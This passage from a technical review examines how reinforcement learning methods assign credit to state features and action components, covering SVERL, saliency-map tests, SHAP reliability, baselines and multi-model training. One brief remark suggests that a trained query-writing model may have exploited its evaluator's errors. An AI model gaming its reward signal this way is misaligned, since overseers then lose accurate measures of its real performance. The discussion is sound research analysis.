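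One example is a small grid where the best move is always north. The two states in the lower row are worth 8 and the two in the upper row are worth 9. An observer who doesn't know where the agent is would predict a return of 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row gets a credit of −0.5. But the agent would go north and collect the same return whether or not it could see which row it was in, so the row's contribution to the agent's performance is zero.

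A component can also get zero credit when it matters to the agent's choice. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so every state has the same value and every square gets zero credit. But Beechey and colleagues point out that when the opponent has two in a row, those two squares determine which square the agent must block.

The same paper introduced a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). In its extended 2025 version, SVERL calculates separate credits for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In each case it compares what happens when different sets of features are known:

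- For **behaviour**, it measures the change in the probability of an action.
- For **outcomes**, it measures the change in the actual expected return when the agent has to act on the known features in this state and sees everything elsewhere.
- For **predictions**, it measures the change in an estimate of the return, while the agent goes on acting with full information.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that passes two junctions. The sign at the first says "right, 10 miles" and the sign at the second says "left, 2 miles". The car follows the arrows. At the first junction both turns lead to routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The arrow and the distance get equal credit in every case:

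| Sign | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The first sign makes the car turn right, so it gets credit for behaviour. It gets none for the outcome because the other turn would have been just as good. Its prediction credit is negative because a "10 miles" sign means the car has further to go than average.

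In the behaviour column, the distance gets half the credit, although Beechey and colleagues describe the car as not using it. This is because SVERL estimates what the agent would do without a feature by averaging over the visited states that match the known features. On this route, "10 miles" appears only with a right arrow, so knowing the distance is enough to predict the turn. The credit faithfully measures how well the distance predicts the action, but not how much the car relies on it.

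The alternative is to fill in the missing feature without regard to the others. If the car ignores the distance, the distance then gets no credit, but the method depends on what the car would do at signs it never meets, such as "left, 10 miles". Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first approach, which takes the other features into account, and they warn that Shapley values do not reveal an agent's internal reasoning.

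Other earlier methods averaged an agent's chosen actions instead of their probabilities. Averaging makes sense for a steering angle but not for separate actions, because the average of "action 1" and "action 3" is not a choice the agent has partly made. Readers can misinterpret even a correct calculation. Beechey and colleagues report that in their earlier paper they accidentally swapped the credits of the two coordinates in a taxi game and still found an explanation for them. They had looked at only some of the contexts that a Shapley value averages over.

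### What carries over to action components

Two of the three explanations carry over easily from features to components. The outcome explanation becomes a component credit based on real returns, and the prediction explanation becomes one based on a critic. Both are simpler for components, because we can run the altered action or score it with the critic, and don't have to guess how an agent would behave if it could not see a feature.

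The behaviour explanation is harder to apply to components, because they are part of the policy's output, whereas state features are its inputs. The outdoor temperature can change the probability that the controller runs the fan, but it makes no sense to ask how much the fan contributed to the controller's choice of the fan. A sequential policy is a partial exception, because each component it chooses becomes an input to its later choices. For example, when the electric heater is off, choosing the gas heater raises the probability of the fan from 0.50 to 0.88.

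So a full explanation of why the controller ran the fan also needs credits for state features. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to connect the two kinds of credit. They take the difference in Q-value between the best action and an alternative, and use Shapley values to divide it among the state features. If the best action is AC and the alternative is the gas heater alone, this difference is the fan's leave-one-out credit of +4. The method could therefore show how much of that +4 comes from the outdoor temperature and how much from the time of night.

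Shi and colleagues apply the method only to fully learned policies that always take the action with the highest Q-value. Without that restriction, a difference in Q-value might be unrelated to the agent's choice. For an agent with a separate actor and critic, the same calculation would explain why the critic gives a higher Q-value to running the fan, which may not be why the actor runs it.

### Testing explanations by intervening

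The four studies described here tested several kinds of explanation by changing the agent's inputs or replacing its whole action, then observing the agent. None removed an individual component of an action, so they provide only indirect evidence about component credits.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a game's screen that most affect a network's output. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on these maps. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not be tested. For instance, one paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

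Atrey and colleagues tested one claim about *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Experts open a tunnel at one side so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. Using an editable version of the game, they shifted or mirrored the bricks. The pattern of highlighting around the tunnel changed, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too.

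The agent might still have learned to aim at some tunnels, so the result refutes only the general claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game's state. The same approach would work for component credits. Suppose someone says the fan gets credit because it carries warm air from the gas heater in the corner. If that is right, moving the heater next to the plants should make most of that credit disappear.

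Multidimensional actions were the subject of a study by Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. SHAP is a widely used software package that estimates Shapley values for the inputs of a model. The agents controlled a lunar lander or one of five simulated robots, with two to eight continuous settings per action. For each input, the researchers averaged the size of its credits for each setting, divided by how much that setting usually varied, and then averaged over all the settings. To test these importance scores, they replaced one input at a time with its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If the scores predict performance, hiding an important input should lower the return more, which gives a negative correlation:

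| Task | Settings per action | Correlation of importance with return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 6 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 8 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 3 | −0.04 |

In the hopper, hiding any input made the return collapse, whatever the input's SHAP score. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP may fail to handle interactions between inputs, and that such breakdowns are more likely when a robot can fall over. But the scores measure how much an input changes the action, whereas the test measures how much hiding it changes the return. A tiny change in one joint can make a hopper fall, so an input with little effect on the action can have a large effect on the return. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that SHAP misrepresented the agent's behaviour.

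Averaging over the settings also removes the information needed to understand a single component. In the swimmer, one velocity reading had a large effect on the first rotor and hardly any on the second. An explanation of why the second rotor turned should use only that rotor's credits.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) credited each input to a robot arm's policy by its effect on whether the arm completed its task. The inputs were two cameras, readings of the arm's own position and a written instruction. Kim and Park divided each run into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate block, such as "wrist camera, phase 2". To calculate Shapley credits, they replaced different sets of blocks with uninformative data and reran the whole task in a simulator, so the arm could respond to the new situations that the missing information led it into.

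They tested the credits on 30 tasks. In the deletion test, they replaced the one to five blocks with the highest credits and measured how much the success rate fell. In the insertion test, they kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained. Higher scores are better in both:

| Ranking of blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley credits from full reruns | 0.810 | 0.104 |
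| Leave-one-out credits from full reruns | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The Shapley credits clearly did better than the change in the immediate action on both tests, but on deletion they were not clearly better than leave-one-out. As with the hopper, the change in the immediate action was at a disadvantage because it measures behaviour, while the tests measure success. The experiment supports using full reruns to explain why the robot succeeds or fails, but it doesn't show which method best explains why the robot made a particular movement.

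Kim and Park also found that some inputs could substitute for earlier ones. Among pairs of blocks with a negative interaction, the later block's average contribution rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when they removed the earlier block. Part of that rise follows from how they selected the pairs, because a negative interaction means that the later block contributes more when the earlier one is missing. But the effect was not just chance, because the average interaction was still −0.066 when they measured 38 of the most negative pairs again in new contexts. Often, later information helped the arm complete the task by a different path from its original one.

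In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) scored the importance of whole decisions. Each score is the expected return from the agent's chosen action minus the expected return if it instead takes one random action and then continues as usual. To test the ranking, they built simplified agents that kept only the highest-ranked decisions and acted randomly otherwise. In 20 small mazes where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava, these agents came closer to the original's performance as they kept more of its top decisions.

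But a ranking based on correlation did about equally well. It counted how often runs failed when the agent had acted randomly in a given state. Those random actions were interventions, so the correlations may have reflected causes, which would explain why the two methods gave similar results. A version for components would randomize only the fan's setting and leave the heaters' settings unchanged. It would still measure how much the fan matters for reward, which doesn't explain why the agent runs it.

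### Making a component unavailable

We can test the agent's choice more directly by taking a component away before it chooses and seeing what it does instead. We return to a saved state, tell the controller that the gas heater is unavailable, and let it choose among the remaining devices. If the credits explain how it chooses, they should predict its new action.

The table shows what four controllers would do. Three of them usually run AC, so we learn little about their differences from their normal behaviour.

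| Controller | Usual action | Without the gas heater |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the true values | AC | B |
| Maximises the additive critic | ABC | BC |
| Follows the rule "gas heater and fan on cold nights" | AC | C |
| Draws each device independently, with t = 2 | AC (70%) | C (70%) |

With the gas heater off, a controller that maximises the true values switches to the electric heater alone and loses 5. Its leave-one-out credits do not predict this. The gas heater's credit is 14 because it is calculated as if the fan would keep running by itself. The full list of include-exclude differences predicts the change correctly. Without the gas heater, the electric heater adds 9, and adding the fan then lowers the value by 1.

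The controller with the additive critic chooses the electric heater and the fan, as its positive credits for both devices predict. Those credits are wrong about the greenhouse, where the fan would lower the value, but they faithfully explain how this controller chooses. The controller that follows a rule leaves the fan running because the rule has no instruction to turn it off. The controller that draws devices independently can't adjust either, because its probability of choosing the electric heater stays at 0.20.

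If we removed the fan, the controller that maximises the true values and the one that follows the rule would both run the gas heater alone, so we could not tell them apart. We should therefore choose cases where the competing explanations predict different actions, and write down the predictions before running the test. The credits should also predict the agent's action better than a simple guess, such as that the agent will keep everything else the same.

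The controller's choice has to take into account that the device is unavailable. If the gas heater fails silently after the controller has chosen AC as usual, the test will measure the heater's leave-one-out effect instead. For a controller that maximises a critic, we can exclude every joint action that contains the gas heater. For a sequential policy, we can set the heater's probability to zero and let the policy make the later choices. Adding a "heater broken" signal to the inputs works only if the agent has learned what that signal means.

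The device should also be unavailable for only one step, because the critic's values assume that the policy can use it again afterwards. Its credits therefore don't predict the effect of removing the device permanently. We should not retrain the agent either, because that would produce a different agent. When Engelhardt and colleagues retrained their hopper without one of its inputs, most versions recovered a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original. A new agent could therefore largely do without inputs that the original depended on.

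The test is harder to define when the components are pieces of text. If a model has written the search query "running shoes", forbidding those exact words may only lead it to write "shoes for running". We would first need a rule for which queries count as the same component. If the rule were too narrow, almost every query would appear easy to replace.

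## Does better training show that the credits are faithful?

Most credit methods come from research on training, where the usual evidence for a method is that agents learn faster or earn more reward with it. Faster learning doesn't show which credits are faithful, because many different credits for the same component train the agent in the same direction on average.

### Many credits, one average update

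*Policy gradient* methods train an actor by trial and error. After the actor draws an action, the algorithm computes the *score*, ∇log π, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. It multiplies the score by a number that says how well the action turned out, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. Over many updates, actions with high numbers become more likely. When the policy draws each component independently, each component has its own score and can have its own number, the *training signal* Xᵢ:

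update for component i = Xᵢ ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ|s)

The simplest signal is the whole return, G. Most methods subtract a *baseline* b from it, so that Xᵢ = G − b. This leaves the average update unchanged if b carries no information about component i's own draw. To see why, suppose first that b is a fixed number. The subtracted part of the update then averages

b Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ) = b Σ ∇πᵢ(aᵢ) = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) = b ∇1 = 0.

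The first step holds because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. The probabilities always sum to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their sum. If b varies, for example with the settings of the other devices, the same argument applies to each value of b, because component i's probabilities don't depend on b.

Suppose the greenhouse controller switches each device on independently with probability one half, and we train the parameter that sets the fan's log-odds. The score is then +½ when the fan is on and −½ when it is off. For each of seven rules, the table shows the fan's signal when the controller runs the gas heater and the fan (AC), and the average and variance of the update over all eight joint actions.

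| Fan's training signal | Signal for AC | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole value | 14 | 0.375 | 19.4 |
| Value minus 20 | −6 | 0.375 | 44.4 |
| Value minus V | 6.5 | 0.375 | 5.4 |
| Value minus value with fan off | 4 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Value minus value with fan on | 0 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Value minus average over the fan's settings | 2 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| Average value given only the fan's setting, minus V | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |

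All seven rules give the same average update, although their signals for AC range from −6 to 14. With a lower-variance signal, the controller needs fewer nights to estimate the update well. But the rule whose signal for AC is 4, the amount the fan adds beside the gas heater, has the same variance as the rule whose signal is 0. The rule with the lowest variance gives the fan 0.75 whenever it is on, even beside the electric heater alone, where the fan lowers the value by 1. Its variance is lowest because it averages out the interactions that an explanation would need to include.

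Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting a critic's estimate as the baseline leaves the average update correct, even if the critic is untrained, as long as the estimate ignores the component's own draw. But the critic's full error passes into the credit. If a critic values the gas heater alone at 17 instead of 10, the fan's signal for AC is 14 − 17 = −3. When the fan is off, the signal is 10 − 17 = −7. The signal is still 4 higher with the fan on, so training goes in the right direction, but a display of the credits would show that the fan did harm.

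This guarantee doesn't cover the difference between two critic estimates, one with the component and one without, because the first estimate depends on the component's own setting. For example, the greenhouse's additive critic always gives the electric heater a credit of +3. If the controller nearly always runs the other two devices, training on that credit would make it more likely to run the electric heater too, although doing so actually lowers the value by 3. Training can therefore expose some wrong credits, namely those that get the average comparison between "on" and "off" wrong.

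### Baselines that use the rest of the action

The usual baseline, V(s), depends only on the state. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, gave each action component its own baseline, which could also depend on all the other components. In a robot hand, for example, the baseline for one joint could depend on the actions chosen for the other joints. COMA had already used this idea for separate agents, and Wu and colleagues applied it to a single policy that samples its action components independently. They also derived a different version for policies that don't sample them independently.

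They mainly recommend subtracting the critic's average over the component's possible settings, which gives the policy-averaged credit. To save computation, one can instead run the critic once with the component at its average setting. For components with separate settings, they note that one could also subtract the highest value in a random sample of settings. If the values were exact and the sample included every setting, no component would get a positive credit, and every device would get zero credit for AC, the best joint action.

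The baseline with the least noise weights each value by the squared size of the score. For an on/off component included with probability p, the squared scores are (1 − p)² and p², so the best baseline is

[p(1 − p)²Q₁ + (1 − p)p²Q₀] / [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = (1 − p)Q₁ + pQ₀.

The least noisy baseline gives an included component a credit of pD, where p is the probability that the policy includes it and D is its include-exclude difference. Policy averaging gives it (1 − p)D. When the policy included the gas heater with probability 0.95 and the fan with probability 0.6, policy averaging made the fan look more important, with a credit of 1.6 against 0.7 for the gas heater. The least noisy baseline reverses the order, with 2.4 for the fan and 13.3 for the gas heater. Both pairs of credits train the policy in the same direction on average.

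Wu and colleagues reported that their baselines consistently improved on state-only ones, though by how much varied with the task. Their tests included a simulated five-fingered hand opening a door and an artificial task with 2,000 action dimensions.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues re-examined such claims in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They measured variance on the usual benchmarks and found that learned baselines of this kind did not reduce it more than state-only baselines did. They also found that the published code for several of these methods differed slightly from the papers' descriptions, and that these differences explained the reported gains. Ben-Gal and Tong cite this work to make the point that only measurement can settle whether such a baseline reduces noise in practice.

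Even a perfect baseline of this kind may help very little, because it removes only the variation caused by the other components' current settings. In the greenhouse, replacing V with the average over the fan's settings cuts the variance by 95%, from 5.4 to 0.27. But if the weather adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every return, the variance falls by only 17%, from 30.4 to 25.3.

### Rewarding only the selected model

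Some training signals do change the average update. Ben-Gal and Tong study one called *winner-take-all*, in which only the model whose answer the router sends out receives the reward. The table applies it to their team of two models, where the router picks model 1's answer with probability 0.8 and a correct answer earns 1:

| Who is correct | Average shared reward | Model 1's average pay under winner-take-all | Model 1's contribution | Reward taken from model 2 |
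|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only model 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only model 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Model 1's contribution is the expected reward with both models minus the reward if model 2's answer were always sent. In every row, model 1's credit equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from model 2.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove a similar result for the update. Winner-take-all trains each model to increase its own expected reward. The update is biased because it leaves out the effect on competitors' rewards. Suppose both answers are correct and model 1 learns a more confident style, which raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9. Its average reward rises by the same amount, but the team's reward is still 1. The bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't depend on the answers, because model 1 then can't influence which answer is selected.

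In eight small systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could compute exact gradients, winner-take-all always ended with a lower team reward than shared reward did. They also compared pairs of unbiased signals in these systems, and learning was faster with the less noisy signal in 36 of 40 cases.

### Where the noise comes from

Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of an update into three parts:

variance = irreducible part + baseline mismatch + estimation noise

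The split applies to any signal that equals the expected reward of the whole joint action, minus a baseline that does not depend on the component's own sampled action, plus random error that averages to zero. The irreducible part remains even with the best baseline. The mismatch grows with the squared distance between the baseline used and the best one, and the estimation noise comes from the random error.

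For the fan, with every device on half the time, the irreducible part is 0.27, all of it from interactions, because the fan's effect changes with the other devices. Using "fan off" as the reference adds a mismatch of 0.41, which gives the 0.67 in the first table. The weather would add another 25 as estimation noise. This breakdown doesn't apply to the signal with no variance, which replaces the value of the joint action with an average over the other devices. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that such signals can be less noisy but require exact averages, which a learning agent doesn't have.

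None of the three parts measures how accurately the signal reflects a component's effect. Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments with three copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, show how far noise and accuracy can diverge. The models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, and a learned router chose which answer to send out. The table gives the mean squared size of the updates relative to shared reward, so a number below 1 means less noise.

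| Signal | Correct removal credit on average? | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal credit | Yes | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated removal credit | Yes | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid | No | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Winner-take-all | No | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The exact credit requires grading every answer, but in training only the selected answer gets a grade. The estimated credit corrects for the missing grades by dividing by the router's probability of picking an answer. As the router becomes more likely to pick some answers, its probabilities for others become tiny and the estimate becomes very noisy. The hybrid signal leaves this division out of its baseline. The average update is still correct, but the signal no longer gives the right removal credit on average. Choosing a usable signal by noise alone would therefore mean rejecting the estimated credit, the only one of the three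 that gives the right credit on average.

### Training with three and nine models

Less noise did not produce better training with three models. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams with shared reward, the estimated removal credit and the hybrid signal, using seven random seeds and 500 updates per run. Accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose by 4.6, 3.4 and 3.3 percentage points respectively, and no signal was clearly better than the others. After the first five seeds, the hybrid seemed to beat the removal credit by 2.9 points (p = 0.007), but the difference disappeared when they added the two remaining planned seeds.

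Shared reward should do worse in larger teams because each model's update also includes noise from all the others. For one of the trained roles, the removal credit's noise relative to shared reward before training was 0.41 with three models, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. These figures are for an improved version of the estimate, which scores an answer by how many other answers agree with it.

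For the test with nine models, Ben-Gal and Tong recorded their predictions before running any team. Each team had three untrained models and two sets of three identical copies. Within a set, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal credit, while all three shared the same starting weights, problems, selected answers and rewards. The router picked answers uniformly at random. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at the three learning rates (step sizes) in the pre-registered test:

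| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The removal credit beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At the highest of these rates, four of the ten copies trained with shared reward collapsed (their accuracy ended more than 5 points below where it started), while none of those trained with the removal credit did. At two still higher rates, average accuracy fell with all three signals.

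This is good evidence that a less noisy signal can speed up training in a large team. But the removal credit did not clearly beat winner-take-all. It did better in 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071), and winner-take-all had the higher average at the middle learning rate. Winner-take-all is a poor measure of contribution, because it rewards a model even when its correct answer is redundant, yet it trained the models nearly as well. The random router made this possible by removing the bias from winner-take-all. It also kept the models from interacting, so the experiment can't show whether the removal credit is correct when they do.

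### Credits that change the direction of training

Cheng and colleagues trained their query-writing model with three kinds of signal, using five runs of 500 steps for each. They then replayed the advertising auction for the queries that each trained model wrote for 1,000 new requests:

| Training signal | Average value of the five queries | Average value of the top advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.3 | 11.25 |
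| Shared reward | 43.3 ± 4.7 | 11.15 |
| Shared reward plus singleton credit | 55.0 ± 4.0 | 11.68 |
| Shared reward plus Shapley credit | 66.7 ± 3.4 | 11.93 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. Shapley credit beat singleton credit by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 17.1), which is strong evidence that it led to better queries in this system.

But the method does more than reduce noise. It subtracts the average credit of the five queries from each one, then rescales and limits the results so that they still sum to zero. If zᵢ is the final adjustment for query i, the words of that query get the signal

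shared advantage + βzᵢ,

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. Cheng and colleagues state that the result isn't a new unbiased policy gradient. The adjustment depends on the query itself, so the proof for baselines doesn't apply.

A simplified case with two queries shows how this can distort training. Suppose query 1 finds nothing and query 2 finds an advertisement worth 10. Their Shapley credits are 0 and 10, or −5 and +5 after subtracting the average. If query 1 instead copies query 2, the set is still worth 10, but each query gets a credit of 5, or 0 after the subtraction. Because copying raises query 1's adjusted credit from −5 to 0, the update can encourage it even though the set gains nothing. The overall gain shows that any such distortion did not outweigh the benefits here, but not that the credits correctly measured each query's contribution.

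The results for shared reward make the comparison harder to interpret. Shared reward gives an unbiased update for the value that the training evaluator assigns to the set, yet the model scored far worse in the auction replay than it had before training. It also scored worse after training with singleton credit. One possible reason is that the model learned to exploit the evaluator's errors. In that case, Shapley credit may have helped partly by steering training away from those errors. In the audit against replays, Shapley credits had also matched the reference only slightly better than singleton credits did, a small gain in accuracy compared with the gain in training.

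Cheng and colleagues also tested the model trained with Shapley credit on 10% of live traffic for a week. Their main measure of value to advertisers was 3.51% higher than with the existing system. This test compared two whole systems rather than two credit rules, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the credits.

*TRACER* provides a closer comparison with and without component credit. The version without it spread the same credit evenly over all the tool outputs, but used the same policy network, reward and training schedule. Results are for 40 questions that the researchers kept out of training, with five runs of each version:

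| Shortening method | Success without credit | Success with credit | Text used without credit | Text used with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off | 74.8% | 77.0% | 0.728 | 0.694 |
| Summarising | 76.2% | 81.0% | 0.560 | 0.541 |
| Dropping predictable clauses | 71.5% | 75.0% | 0.736 | 0.706 |

The amount of text is measured relative to keeping all of it, and only for successful sessions. Component credit improved both measures with all three shortening methods, and the pooled difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008).

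However, the comparison adds or removes the bonus for saved text and the deduction for predicted later cost together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the counterfactual prediction. *TRACER* also sets the deduction to zero whenever the model predicts that trimming an output will lower the later cost. The credit therefore leaves out some of the benefits the model predicts, though this may be sensible for training.

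The *TRACER* paper acknowledges that its update is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient of its stated objective. It also says that the comparison shows that decisions improved, but not that the predicted consequences are correct, so the researchers separately replayed the agent with individual outputs restored.

### Usefulness as evidence

Training gains can still be evidence that the credits contain information. If adding a credit changes the average direction of training, and the agent improves on new tasks in run after run, the credit is unlikely to be meaningless. Shapley credit and *TRACER*'s credit therefore probably contain some information about which components to favour. Even a baseline that only reduces noise has to predict part of the variation in reward. The nine-model result suggests that the removal credit's baseline contained some information about how the other models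 would do.

But training can use information that is far too weak to explain a single decision. In Cheng and colleagues' audit, the evaluator correctly predicted whether adding a query would raise or lower the value only 59% of the time. If the errors were independent, there would be about a 96% chance that most of 100 such predictions were right, so the combined effect of many updates could still be to improve the policy. An advertiser asking about one query would have to rely on a single prediction.

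A poor training result is equally hard to interpret, because the estimated removal credit is right on average but can be so noisy that it is a worse training signal than one that is wrong on average. The hybrid signal did not improve training with three models either, but shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal in that case, so the difference may have been too small to detect.

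A control with shuffled credits would test whether the training gains depend on which query gets which credit. Cheng and colleagues could randomly reassign the five credits among the queries in each set, keeping their values and total the same, and train again. If the model did just as well, the benefit would have come from the size or spread of the adjustments. If it did worse, that would be much better evidence that the credits contain information about individual queries. However, credits that only favoured generally useful kinds of query could pass the same test while being wrong about a particular set.
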